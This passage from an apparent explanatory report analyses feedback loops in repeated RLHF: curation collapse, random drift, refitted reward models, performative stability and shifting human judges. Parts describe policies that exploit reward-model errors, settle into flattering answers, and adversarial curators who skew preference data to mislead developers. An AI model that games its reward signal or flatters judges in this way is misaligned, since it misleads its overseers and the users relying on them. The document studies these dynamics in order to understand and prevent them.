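where p_t is the policy after t rounds and the average is over its outputs. This is the reset formula with λ = 1, so t rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to one round of RLHF with λ = t. Smaller menus give weaker selection, because no output's probability can grow more than M-fold in a round. With a premium of 0.3, one round takes "plot twist" from 2% to about 2.3% if users choose between two answers, 2.5% with four, and 2.7% with very many.

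They prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((M − 1) / M) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward available. The improvement is fastest when outputs differ a lot in reward, and it stops when they are all equally good. In the long run, the policy converges to the first policy restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Everything else disappears, including answers that users liked only slightly less.

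The two versions of the tic are special cases of this theorem. If users reward only playfulness, the outputs that remain are the first policy's playful answers, 11% of which contain "plot twist". If users reward only the phrase, all the remaining outputs contain it. The size of the reward for the phrase affects only how long this takes.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the reward stays the same in every round, the new policy reproduces the distribution of picks exactly, and the first policy already produces some outputs with the highest possible reward. Real users disagree and change their minds, and training data are finite. Still, when Ferbach and colleagues rewarded images according to the classifier's probability that they showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to producing images of aeroplanes within ten rounds.

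Adding data that didn't come from the loop can prevent the collapse. In the confidence experiment, when two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the policy's KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded forever if curated outputs make up less than 1/M of the training data, where M is the number of options, and the rest comes from the original distribution. With four options and 20% curated outputs, the bound is about 1.39.

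A similar calculation for the tic gives a rough idea of how much outside data is enough. Let c be the share of training data that comes from curated outputs, and let the rest come from the original policy, which uses the phrase in 2% of answers. With a premium of 0.3 and many options, curation multiplies the share of a rare phrase by nearly 1.35. The phrase stays fairly rare if 1.35 × c is below 1, or c is below about 74%, because each round's original data then dilutes the phrase faster than selection spreads it. The phrase settles at 2.4% of answers when a third of the data is curated, 3.0% when half is, and 63% when 90% is.

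### Mixed motives and mixed models

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, drop the assumption that all curators pick according to the same reward. In their model, some curators follow a different one, possibly to mislead the developer. The effect on ordinary users depends on the covariance, over the current policy's outputs, between the two groups' exponentiated rewards. The users' expected reward keeps rising if this covariance is positive, but may stall, oscillate or fall if it is negative.

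One experiment tested the effect of wrong preference labels on CIFAR-10, using simulated users who ranked the ten classes, with aeroplanes first. When a random fifth of the labels were flipped, the generator still made a fair number of images from the top two classes, and the average reward rose slightly before it began to fluctuate. When the flipped fifth was instead chosen to work against the users, the reward fell round after round, and the least popular classes came to dominate. Random flips turn a 73% preference into a 64% one, which shrinks a score gap of 1 to 0.57 but doesn't change its sign. The chosen flips were wrong in a consistent direction, so their effects accumulated.

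Real photographs gave less protection here because they pulled the class proportions back towards those of the original data, not towards what users wanted. Outside data affects a spurious feature in the same way, by returning the policy to the original distribution, including any faults in it.

Developers also train on text and images from other companies' systems, so a model can inherit choices made for someone else's users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that learn partly from each other's outputs. They prove that the pair settles at a stable point if each round contains enough real data. At that point, adding more human-curated data for one model can lower the reward its own users get from it. This can't happen to an isolated model whose curators share its users' preferences.

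In their image experiment, one model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers raised the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. Its reward increased when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. Above 30%, its reward fell because much of the extra data pushed the warm model towards the cool model's outputs.

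They also give a worked example with a captioning model and an image model, in which curation points in a good direction but the coupling between the models reverses its effect. With the numbers they chose, repeated retraining would move the pair away from the stable point, because each full cycle multiplies one component of the deviation by about −1.6. The colour experiment, where the models settled, is better evidence that extra curation can backfire.

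### Random drift of the policy

A feature can also spread when no reward favours it, directly or through hitchhiking. Suppose the developers keep K outputs per round, train the next policy to reproduce them, and discard the rest. If a share p of the policy's outputs contain the phrase, chance determines how many of the K do. The new share has an average of p and a variance of

p(1 − p) / K.

The next round starts from the phrase's new share of answers, and nothing returns it to the old one. Population geneticists use the same model for gene variants that have no effect on survival. Once the phrase reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there. Since the expected share never changes, a phrase that starts at 2% has a 2% chance of ending up in every answer. It's doubtful whether this counts as proxy optimisation, because the phrase doesn't raise any score.

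With K = 1,000, the standard deviation of the share after one round is 0.44 percentage points. After 20 rounds it is about 2 points, and the phrase has roughly a 16% chance of having disappeared. A feature that begins in half of all answers would take about 1,400 rounds on average to reach 0% or 100%, far more than any developer is likely to run.

With K = 10, the phrase "plot twist" disappears in the first round 82% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of the ten kept outputs contains it, so its share rises to 10% or more. A feature that starts at one half reaches 0% or 100% after about 14 rounds on average. In such a small sample, chance can also outweigh a real premium. Even with the direct premium of 0.3, "plot twist" would be missing from the ten kept outputs 76% of the time.

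With λ = 1, whether selection or chance dominates depends roughly on K times the premium. If this product is much larger than 1, selection usually determines what happens to a feature that is already fairly common. Ferbach and colleagues kept 2,500 images per round, so random drift would shift the share of a class that makes up a tenth of the images by about 0.6 percentage points in one round and 1.9 over ten. Three independent runs of their experiment gave similar results, which suggests that the classifier caused most of the growing imbalance. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between their theory and finite-sample simulations shrank quickly as they raised the sample size from 4 to 64.

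Large RLHF projects collect tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so random drift should barely affect a feature that occurs across all kinds of prompts. Drift could matter more for habits confined to a rare type of prompt. If only ten of the kept outputs are sonnets, for example, the model's sonnet-writing habits could drift more. The formula probably overstates this effect, because a language model also learns to write sonnets from its other training data. Keeping old outputs or using a strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would reduce the drift further.

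## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the system's own outputs

In the "plot twist" calculations, every reward model gave the phrase the same extra reward. But developers refit the reward model to judgements of the current policy's answers, so what it can learn changes as the answers change. Refitting can remove an error because judges now see the answers that the error encouraged. It can also leave an error in place if the policy no longer produces the answers that would reveal it.

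### How new comparisons correct errors

If answers with references tend to win in the first round, and hardly any of those references are invented, the reward model will probably give high scores to answers with invented references too. Training the system on these scores makes such answers more common. In the next round, judges who check the references reject these answers, and the refitted reward model scores them lower. A reward model fitted only once would keep overrating them.

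In 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training and saw endless Pong volleys, which show what can happen without this correction. The early policy played badly, so the comparisons probably contained little evidence about long rallies. A reward model could learn from them that losing a point is bad without learning that an endless volley does not win points.

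Wolf and colleagues studied the effects of refitting over four complete rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could check at any point whether the policy was improving by that judge's standard. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained on had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated judge picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Their penalty coefficient of 0.0001 corresponds to λ = 10,000. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

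In the first round, training past a KL divergence of about 200 pushed the simulated judge's average score below zero, which is severe overoptimisation. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had a positive average score past that divergence. When the researchers also kept all earlier comparisons, the small reward model's scores moved closer to the judge's with each round.

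The gains became small after three rounds for most methods, but the experiment ended after four, so only one further round supports a plateau. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration at the end. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of scores and found disagreement that the averages hid. The two models diverged again at high KL divergence in every round, though fastest in the first. Refitting seems to have widened the region where the reward model was reliable, but long enough training still took the policy outside it.

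### What to keep from earlier rounds

Keeping every earlier comparison gave the best results, with the clearest advantage at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This could be because old comparisons contain information that new ones lack, or because keeping them made the dataset larger. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on everything had four times as many comparisons as one trained on the newest batch. When Wolf and colleagues sampled equally from all rounds while holding the total fixed, the results were only slightly better than with the newest batch alone, so most of the advantage probably came from having more comparisons.

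Keeping the old reward models helped less than keeping all the comparisons. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or training on the lowest score from any of the models came close to the result of keeping all the comparisons.

The choice of starting policy made a bigger difference. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust option. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the judge was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

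A better reward model may not be able to repair such a policy, because training can reinforce only the answers the policy produces. If earlier rounds have cut a sensible answer's probability to one in a million, the policy will almost never produce it during 6,000 steps, however highly the new reward model would score it. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of narrowing. Restarting restores the original range of answers but discards what the policy had learned, so each round can improve the policy only as much as a single round of training allows. When a program checks the answers, as it did for the maths agents, there are fewer mistakes to carry forward, so the case for continuing instead of restarting is stronger.

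### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refitting can also entrench errors. A change to the policy affects its future scores in two ways. It changes which answers the policy gives, and it changes the data for the next reward model, which may then score every answer differently. Ordinary training takes account only of the change in answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the missing part parameter steering, and they show that including it would mean replacing the score r(x, y) with

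r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if refitting gave this answer slightly more weight, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. Their product measures how much the policy's average score would rise or fall if the reward model were trained on this answer. I(x, y) equals −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the reward model's loss on the answer, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

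With accurate feedback, adding this term can steer the policy toward true quality rather than toward whatever raises the next reward model's scores. Suppose refitting minimises the squared error between scores and true quality on the policy's own answers, and the reward model is free to raise or lower all its scores by the same amount. After refitting, the average error must be zero, because otherwise a uniform shift would reduce the squared error. The policy's average score then equals its average true quality, so training for the score after refitting is the same as training for quality. Without the term, training also exploits scoring errors that the next refit would remove.

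This argument depends on what the feedback measures. If judges like flattery, "true quality" in the calculation includes flattery. Feedback from comparisons reveals only differences between scores, so the average score no longer has to match average quality. Gauthier and colleagues derive a version of the steering term for comparisons, but it doesn't remove the judges' biases.

They also prove that ordinary training can settle at a bad point. In their simplest case, an answer is a list of quantities, the reward model is a weighted sum of them, and the policy gives a single answer each round. Suppose there are two quantities, detail and flattery, and the best answer has 2 units of detail and no flattery. Let true quality be 10 × exp(−0.3d²), where d is the distance from that best answer, and replace the KL penalty with 0.1 times the sum of the squared quantities.

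If the reward model starts with small, equal weights on detail and flattery, the highest-scoring answer has equal amounts of both. Feedback on this answer measures their combined effect on quality but not their separate effects, so each update multiplies both weights by the same factor. The loop settles at about 2.3 units of each, where true quality is 2.1. Removing the flattery would raise true quality to 9.8, but the system never produces an answer without flattery. Because the reward model correctly scores the current answer at 2.1, further updates change nothing.

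The example is extreme because the policy's answers never vary. Some answers with less flattery would have revealed which weight in the reward model to reduce. Gauthier and colleagues ran a less restrictive simulation with ten quantities, some random variation in the answers, and a small neural network as the reward model. With ordinary training, the answers improved at first and then moved away from the best one. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the problem. Keeping all earlier data also brought the smaller network close to the best answer, but increasing its memory from 1 recent answer to 500 did not reliably help. A small network presumably has to lose accuracy elsewhere to fit the latest answers, unless the older data remain in its training set.

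### Correcting for the policy's influence

Calculating H⁻¹ for a large model is impractical, so Gauthier and colleagues propose an approximation that lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. It requires the simulated judge's opinion of each candidate answer. They also propose a second version, which estimates the reward model's error from its last update. If that update lowered an answer's score relative to a comparison answer's, they assume the answer is still overrated.

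Both versions were tested on a Llama policy with one billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short answers, and the method picked one to train the policy on. A frozen copy of the original Llama model served as the judge. Another language model then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the policy trained with access to the judge's judgments beat the ordinary policy 63.2% of the time, and the one trained without access beat it 54.6% of the time.

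The second result is weak. The policy with the correction beat the other on 242 questions, lost on 201, and tied on 374. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training used one random seed and ran on a laptop.

The stronger result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The simulated judge rated each answer by the probability the original Llama model assigned to its words, which is not a measure of truth. The policy started as that model, so access to the judge may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to where it began. A comparison with the original Llama would have tested this, but Gauthier and colleagues compared only the trained policies with one another.

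The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction and has a single minimum. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. In their small simulation, the researchers measured the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature at each one. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. In the Llama test they retrained only the reward model's final layer, which makes the loss convex, so it doesn't show how well the method works when a developer retrains the whole network.

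### Why refitting helped in one study and failed in the other

Differences in set-up could explain most of the apparent conflict. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by retraining a whole reward model on thousands of comparisons and restarting the policy each round. In the Llama test, Gauthier and colleagues adjusted one layer after every few comparisons, discarded old comparisons and never restarted the policy. The results agree fairly well where the studies overlap. Both found that continuing from the latest policy went badly, that keeping all earlier data helped, and that larger reward models did better.

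The studies also used different standards of success. Wolf and colleagues asked whether later rounds beat the first, while Gauthier and colleagues asked whether ordinary training did as well as training that accounted for the policy's influence. A loop can improve for three rounds and still settle well short of the best available policy. To find out which difference between the studies matters most, researchers would have to vary the size of the reward model, the stored data and the starting policy in one experiment.

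Both studies used a simulated judge whose standard never changed, and they counted any departure from that judge as an error. If the 7-billion-parameter judge favours long answers, a small reward model that learns to favour them becomes more accurate by the measure Wolf and colleagues used. Refitting can correct a reward model's errors in predicting what its judges prefer, but it cannot correct a bias that the judges show in every round.

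### When every answer has the feature

Even judges who dislike a feature can lose the ability to reduce it. A reward model learns about "plot twist" only from mixed pairs, because when both answers contain the phrase, or neither does, its premium cancels out of the difference in scores. If a share p of answers to a prompt contain the phrase and developers sample two answers independently, the probability of a mixed pair is

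p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The share of mixed pairs, in which only one answer contains the phrase, is 50% when half the answers contain it, but only about 2% when 99% do. The table shows the effect for a round of 10,000 comparisons. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the estimated premium due to chance, which is roughly 2/√n for n mixed pairs when judges are almost evenly split. In the last column, one answer in each pair comes from the first policy, which used the phrase 2% of the time.

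| Share of answers with the phrase | Mixed pairs, both answers current | Uncertainty in premium | Mixed pairs, one answer from first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 392 | 0.10 | 392 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.03 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 0.05 | 8,840 |
| 99% | 198 | 0.14 | 9,704 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 0.45 | 9,790 |
| 100% | 0 | no estimate | 9,800 |

Suppose the judges mildly dislike the phrase and pick the answer containing it in 45% of mixed pairs. The correct premium is then about −0.2. When 99% of answers contain the phrase, the estimate has the wrong sign by chance about 8% of the time, and at 99.9% this rises to about a third. At 100%, even judges who hate the phrase cannot vote against it, because both answers in every pair contain it.

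A rare feature also produces few mixed pairs, but if it spreads, the number grows and judges get more chances to reject it. Once the feature passes 50%, further spread reduces those chances. In the direct-premium example with resets, mixed pairs peak in about the thirteenth round and make up only 1.2% of comparisons by the thirtieth.

The overall share can also be misleading, since judges compare answers to the same prompt. If half the prompts ask for stories, and every story contains "plot twist" but no other answer does, the phrase appears in 50% of answers but there are no mixed pairs. A developer would have to check the share separately for each kind of prompt.

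Comparing new answers with old ones brings back mixed pairs, in which only one answer contains the phrase. When 99% of current answers contain it, pairing a current answer with one from the first policy gives a mixed pair 97% of the time. Using a tenth of the 10,000 comparisons for such pairings would raise the number of mixed pairs from 198 to about 1,150. Gauthier and colleagues paired their policy's answers with those of a frozen model, which has the same effect, and the older snapshots that Bai and colleagues showed to crowdworkers would also have helped.

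These pairs need new judgments. Stored comparisons from the first round still contain mixed pairs, but they record only what judges thought when the phrase was rare. Old and new answers also differ in many ways besides the phrase. If the new ones are more accurate, judges will usually pick them, and the reward model may attribute some of that preference to the phrase, much as it did when the phrase occurred with playfulness. Deleting the phrase from a current answer and asking judges to compare the two versions would give a cleaner test.

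### Stable reward models

Wolf and colleagues relate repeated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A traffic forecast, for instance, can send drivers to another road. A model is performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that it induces. For a reward model, this means that if developers train a policy on its scores, collect judgements of the new answers and refit, they get the same reward model back. In symbols, its parameters φ_S satisfy

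φ_S = the φ that minimises E_{D(φ_S)}[loss(φ)],

where D(φ_S) is the distribution of judged outputs after training on φ_S.

This definition tests the reward model only on the outputs that now occur. The flattering answer with a quality of 2.1 passes because its score is correct, even though a much better answer exists. Performative optimality, a stronger standard, compares reward models by their loss on the data each would induce. Even this standard measures how well the reward model predicts judgements, not how good the policy's answers are.

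Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the classical conditions under which repeated refitting reaches a stable model. Let m be the minimum curvature of the loss, L the maximum rate at which its gradient changes, and ε the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. If

εL / m < 1,

then refitting converges to a unique stable model, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

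RLHF can violate this condition through both ε and m. In the reweighting formula, a small change in the phrase's premium changes the phrase's share by λp(1 − p) times that amount, so ε grows with λ. Wolf and colleagues used a λ of 10,000 and stopped well before the formula's optimum, but they too conclude that small changes in the reward model can cause large changes in the policy, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

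Saturation reduces m. If a fraction p of answers contain the phrase, and judges prefer the answer with the phrase in a fraction q of mixed pairs, the curvature of the loss with respect to the premium is 2p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). With judges evenly split, the curvature falls from 0.125 when half the answers contain the phrase to 0.005 when 99% do. When all of them do, the curvature is zero and the comparisons don't determine the premium.

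Some feedback loops have no stable model. An example from Farina and Perdomo can be read as a forecast of road congestion on a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (congested). If the forecast is above one half, drivers stay away and the outcome is 0. Otherwise they all come and the outcome is 1. Refitting to the latest outcome therefore makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Something similar could happen in RLHF if developers restart the policy each round and discard old comparisons. Suppose "plot twist" has a premium of 1 and λ is 20. One round increases the phrase's frequency from 2% of answers to practically all of them. The next batch of 1,000 comparisons then has no mixed pairs, so a reward model fitted only to that batch may give the phrase no premium, and the policy trained on it would use the phrase in only 2% of answers again. The following batch has about 39 mixed pairs,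 and the premium comes back.

Keeping all the data stops the alternation in both cases. A forecast equal to the average of all past outcomes settles at one half. In the RLHF case, the 39 mixed pairs from the first round stay in the training set, and no later batch contains a mixed pair that could outweigh them. The premium therefore persists, and the phrase stays in every answer permanently.

Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result about mixtures of models. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, however the data respond to the predictions. Refitting to all past data is one such method under suitable conditions on the loss. The guarantee applies to the random mixture, but RLHF developers usually train on the newest reward model.

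### What retraining can recover

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences its own data. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time is a × quality + b × prediction, where quality doesn't depend on the model. If f_t is the prediction in round t, retraining with squared error gives

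f_{t+1} = (a × quality + b × f_t) / (1 + δ),

where δ is the strength of a penalty on large predictions.

With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and the predictions converge to quality, even though the platform's own influence has nine times the weight of quality. With b = 2 and no penalty, the predictions roughly double each round. Setting δ = 4 makes them converge to a thirtieth of quality, so they are on the wrong scale but still rank the videos correctly. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the ranking.

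The ranking can be wrong if the platform influences some videos more than others. Suppose the quality term a × quality is 0.05 for one video and 0.06 for another, and b is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12, so the worse video ranks higher.

Hardt also considers language models trained on a mixture of fresh human text and their predecessor's output. If the predecessor generates 90% of each new training set, the model's distance from the human distribution still shrinks by a tenth per round and reaches a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. Keeping all the old data makes this much slower. With the same proportions in each addition to the pool, the distance falls roughly as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so reaching a tenth of the original distance would take on the order of ten billion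 rounds.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old comparisons helps, because Hardt assumes unlimited data in every round. Under that assumption, keeping old data can't reduce sampling error, which was probably its main benefit in the four-round experiment. Hardt's language models also train on unselected text, whereas a reward model's old comparisons include judgements that may still be valid.

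Hardt's results hold even if the model changes how often each kind of input appears, provided that none disappears. RLHF can break this condition when a feature saturates. The signal that retraining recovers is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In RLHF, this would include any taste for "plot twist" that the judges bring to every round. Hardt also allows this signal to change over time. If it settles, the predictions converge to its final form, but if it keeps changing, there may be no single stable point for retraining to reach.

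## How the judges change

Hardt allows the judges' taste for "plot twist" to change over time, as long as the policy doesn't cause the change. But judges read many of the policy's answers, and reading them may change what they notice, believe or enjoy. The policy would then affect both the answers judges see and how they judge them.

### Standards that follow the judged set

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's standards shift when what they are looking for becomes rare. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for some students and fell in steps to 6% for the others. By the end, the second group was calling dots from the middle of the range blue, though they had earlier called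 such dots not blue.

Similar experiments used computer-generated faces and short research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more borderline ones.

| Question | People | Judgements each | Share of targets | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
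| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| Is this face a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| Should we reject this proposal? | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

The coefficient measures how differently the two groups' judgements changed over the trials, depending on where an item lay in the range. It is on a log-odds scale, so it doesn't convert simply into a percentage of changed verdicts, but all three intervals exclude zero.

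The shift still appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced it but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, the shift reversed, and people called fewer of the middling dots blue.

RLHF deliberately changes how common different kinds of answers are. If training makes rude answers rare, judges may start to count brusque ones as rude, and the policy's answers could become more and more ingratiating. If flattery becomes common, judges may stop noticing mild flattery. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because it comes from one experiment with 22 students.

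Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the colour shift. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change* proposes new replications. In a March 2026 comment on that page, a researcher reported, without data, that they had reproduced the first dot study but that a student had failed to replicate it with online participants.

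Clearer Thinking, which runs a project to replicate psychology studies, tested a related finding in 2024 that women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common among those they saw. The finding failed to replicate. The original study had 419 participants and a coefficient of 3.85, while the replication had 201 participants and a coefficient of 0.53 (95% interval −0.38 to 1.43). The replicators mostly attribute the failure to the design, which seldom included the mid-sized bodies most likely to change category, and they don't treat it as strong evidence against the effect. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that other researchers found the effect for women's bodies but not for men's.

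The direction of the shift also depends on whether people find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 online participants classify dots with and without feedback after each one. Once blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the 2018 study, but fewer with it. In a pilot, the effect sizes were 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 in the opposite direction with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves answering "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes come from wrongly answering "blue".

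Someone comparing two chatbot answers usually has no answer key, so the version without feedback is probably the closer match. But a simulated judge that learns might shift in the opposite direction from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on correctly labelled items in which one category became rare. In a later test, the network recognised all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones.

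### Criteria that people revise as they grade

Levari's participants applied one label, but people who judge text usually have several criteria in mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who use language models at work. The participants evaluated a model's lists of entities mentioned in tweets. They chose criteria and marked outputs good or bad, and a tool then searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

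Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list containing something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

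One participant twice marked an output bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though they didn't believe it was bad. So a judge may have changed their mind even when their verdicts look consistent.

The study was small and qualitative, and the participants graded outputs from one unchanging system. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make. A retrained model would make new mistakes, which might lead people to revise their criteria again.

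### What a comparison cancels

Some changes in the judges' standards never reach the reward model. Suppose a judge values an answer at

q + w × f − c,

where q is its quality apart from the phrase "plot twist", f is 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if not, w is the weight the judge gives the phrase, and c is the judge's strictness. If people rate answers one at a time, strictness matters. An answer with a value of 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time under the same formula that links scores to choices, and if c rises by 1, this falls to 50%.

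When people compare answers A and B, only the difference in value matters:

(q_A + w f_A − c) − (q_B + w f_B − c) = (q_A − q_B) + w(f_A − f_B).

However harsh judges become, the reward model learns the same thing as long as they are equally harsh to both answers, because the harshness cancels out when the answers are compared.

The weight w doesn't cancel in a mixed pair. If it falls from 0.3 to −0.2, the answer with the phrase goes from winning 57% of otherwise equal pairs to winning 45%, and the next reward model should penalise the phrase. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is a change of this kind, because judges now penalise breaking it less but penalise other faults as much as before. A general loss of attention also affects the policy. If every difference in value halves, a 73% preference becomes 62%, which has the same effect as halving λ.

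The shift that Levari and colleagues found may involve more than a change in strictness. Albrecht and Spektor discuss range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest values they have seen and partly by its rank among the items they have seen. Range seems to matter, because in a 2022 study they cite, widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the shift.

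A change in ranks can alter how different two answers seem to judges who go partly by rank. Suppose answer lengths are at first spread evenly between 50 and 250 words. A 210-word and a 240-word answer differ in rank by 15 percentage points. If training then puts 90% of answers between 200 and 250 words, evenly spread, the same two answers differ by 54 points. These judges would see a bigger difference in length than before, and any preference for the longer answer might grow.

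The conference abstract that reported the colour replications gives some support for this idea. When 90% of the colours came from one category, people also rated the similarity of the colours differently, although nobody had asked them to name a category. But Levari and colleagues showed items one at a time, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the shift would remain if people compared items in pairs.

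### When people learn from the system

Judges may also take on the system's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with a task that has a right answer. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

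The researchers then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The extra bias came from noise in the answers. When the training labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias towards "sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, because always guessing "sad" is the best strategy if nothing else in the labels is predictable.

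The policy update can amplify a bias in this way even if the reward model does not. If the reward model learns that judges prefer the answer with a given feature in 53% of otherwise equal mixed pairs, it gives that feature a premium of 0.12. At λ = 5, the policy update then raises the feature's share of answers from 50% to 65%.

Next, new groups of 50 people did the face task. Each person gave an answer, saw another answer and could then change their own. The other answer came from the biased classifier in one group and, in a comparison group, from people who had themselves learned from the first group's answers.

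| | With the classifier | With other people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after a disagreement | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| Answered "sad" before the interaction | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Answered "sad" during the interaction | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before they saw the answer from the classifier or from other people, so they weren't just copying it. With the classifier, the rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, but it did not change significantly with other people.

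The classifier was more biased than the people in the comparison group, which accounts for part of the difference. Participants' beliefs about the source of the answers also mattered. When the researchers passed the classifier off as a person, the rate of "sad" answers rose only to 55.3% by the last block, and when they passed human answers off as AI, it rose to 54.6%.

Good advice had a lasting effect too. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. The average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. Average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points after they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking judges whether the model has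 affected them may therefore reveal little.

A third experiment is closer to RLHF, where judges don't usually see a model's verdict on the question they are answering, because participants saw only a model's outputs. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked White men more often when asked which person in a row of photographs was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

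These experiments with people demonstrate both halves of a feedback loop, but Glickman and Sharot did not run the full loop. They trained the face classifier once and used new people at each stage, so nobody knows whether retraining it on the newly biased answers would have increased the bias further. When people did the face task alone, their initial bias shrank with practice, which suggests that time away from the model might undo some of its influence.

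### Growing to like a style, or tiring of it

With a matter of taste, such as a catchphrase, exposure could make judges like it more or less. They might come to think of "plot twist" as how a good answer sounds, or they might get sick of it. We can see how much this matters by changing the earlier example with resets, a starting premium of 0.3 and λ = 1, so that the premium rises or falls in proportion to the phrase's current share of answers, by 1 point for a share of 100%.

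| Rounds | Steady taste | Judges tire of it | Judges grow to like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 29% | 17% | 63% |
| 20 | 89% | 28% | almost 100% |

If the judges tire of the phrase, its share settles at 30%, where the premium reaches zero. Tiring stops the phrase from taking over, even though the judges never reject it outright. This works because at 30%, unlike at 100%, there are still plenty of mixed pairs in which the judges can express their boredom. With λ above about 9.5, tiring would overcorrect, and the phrase's share would swing above and below 30% instead of settling there.

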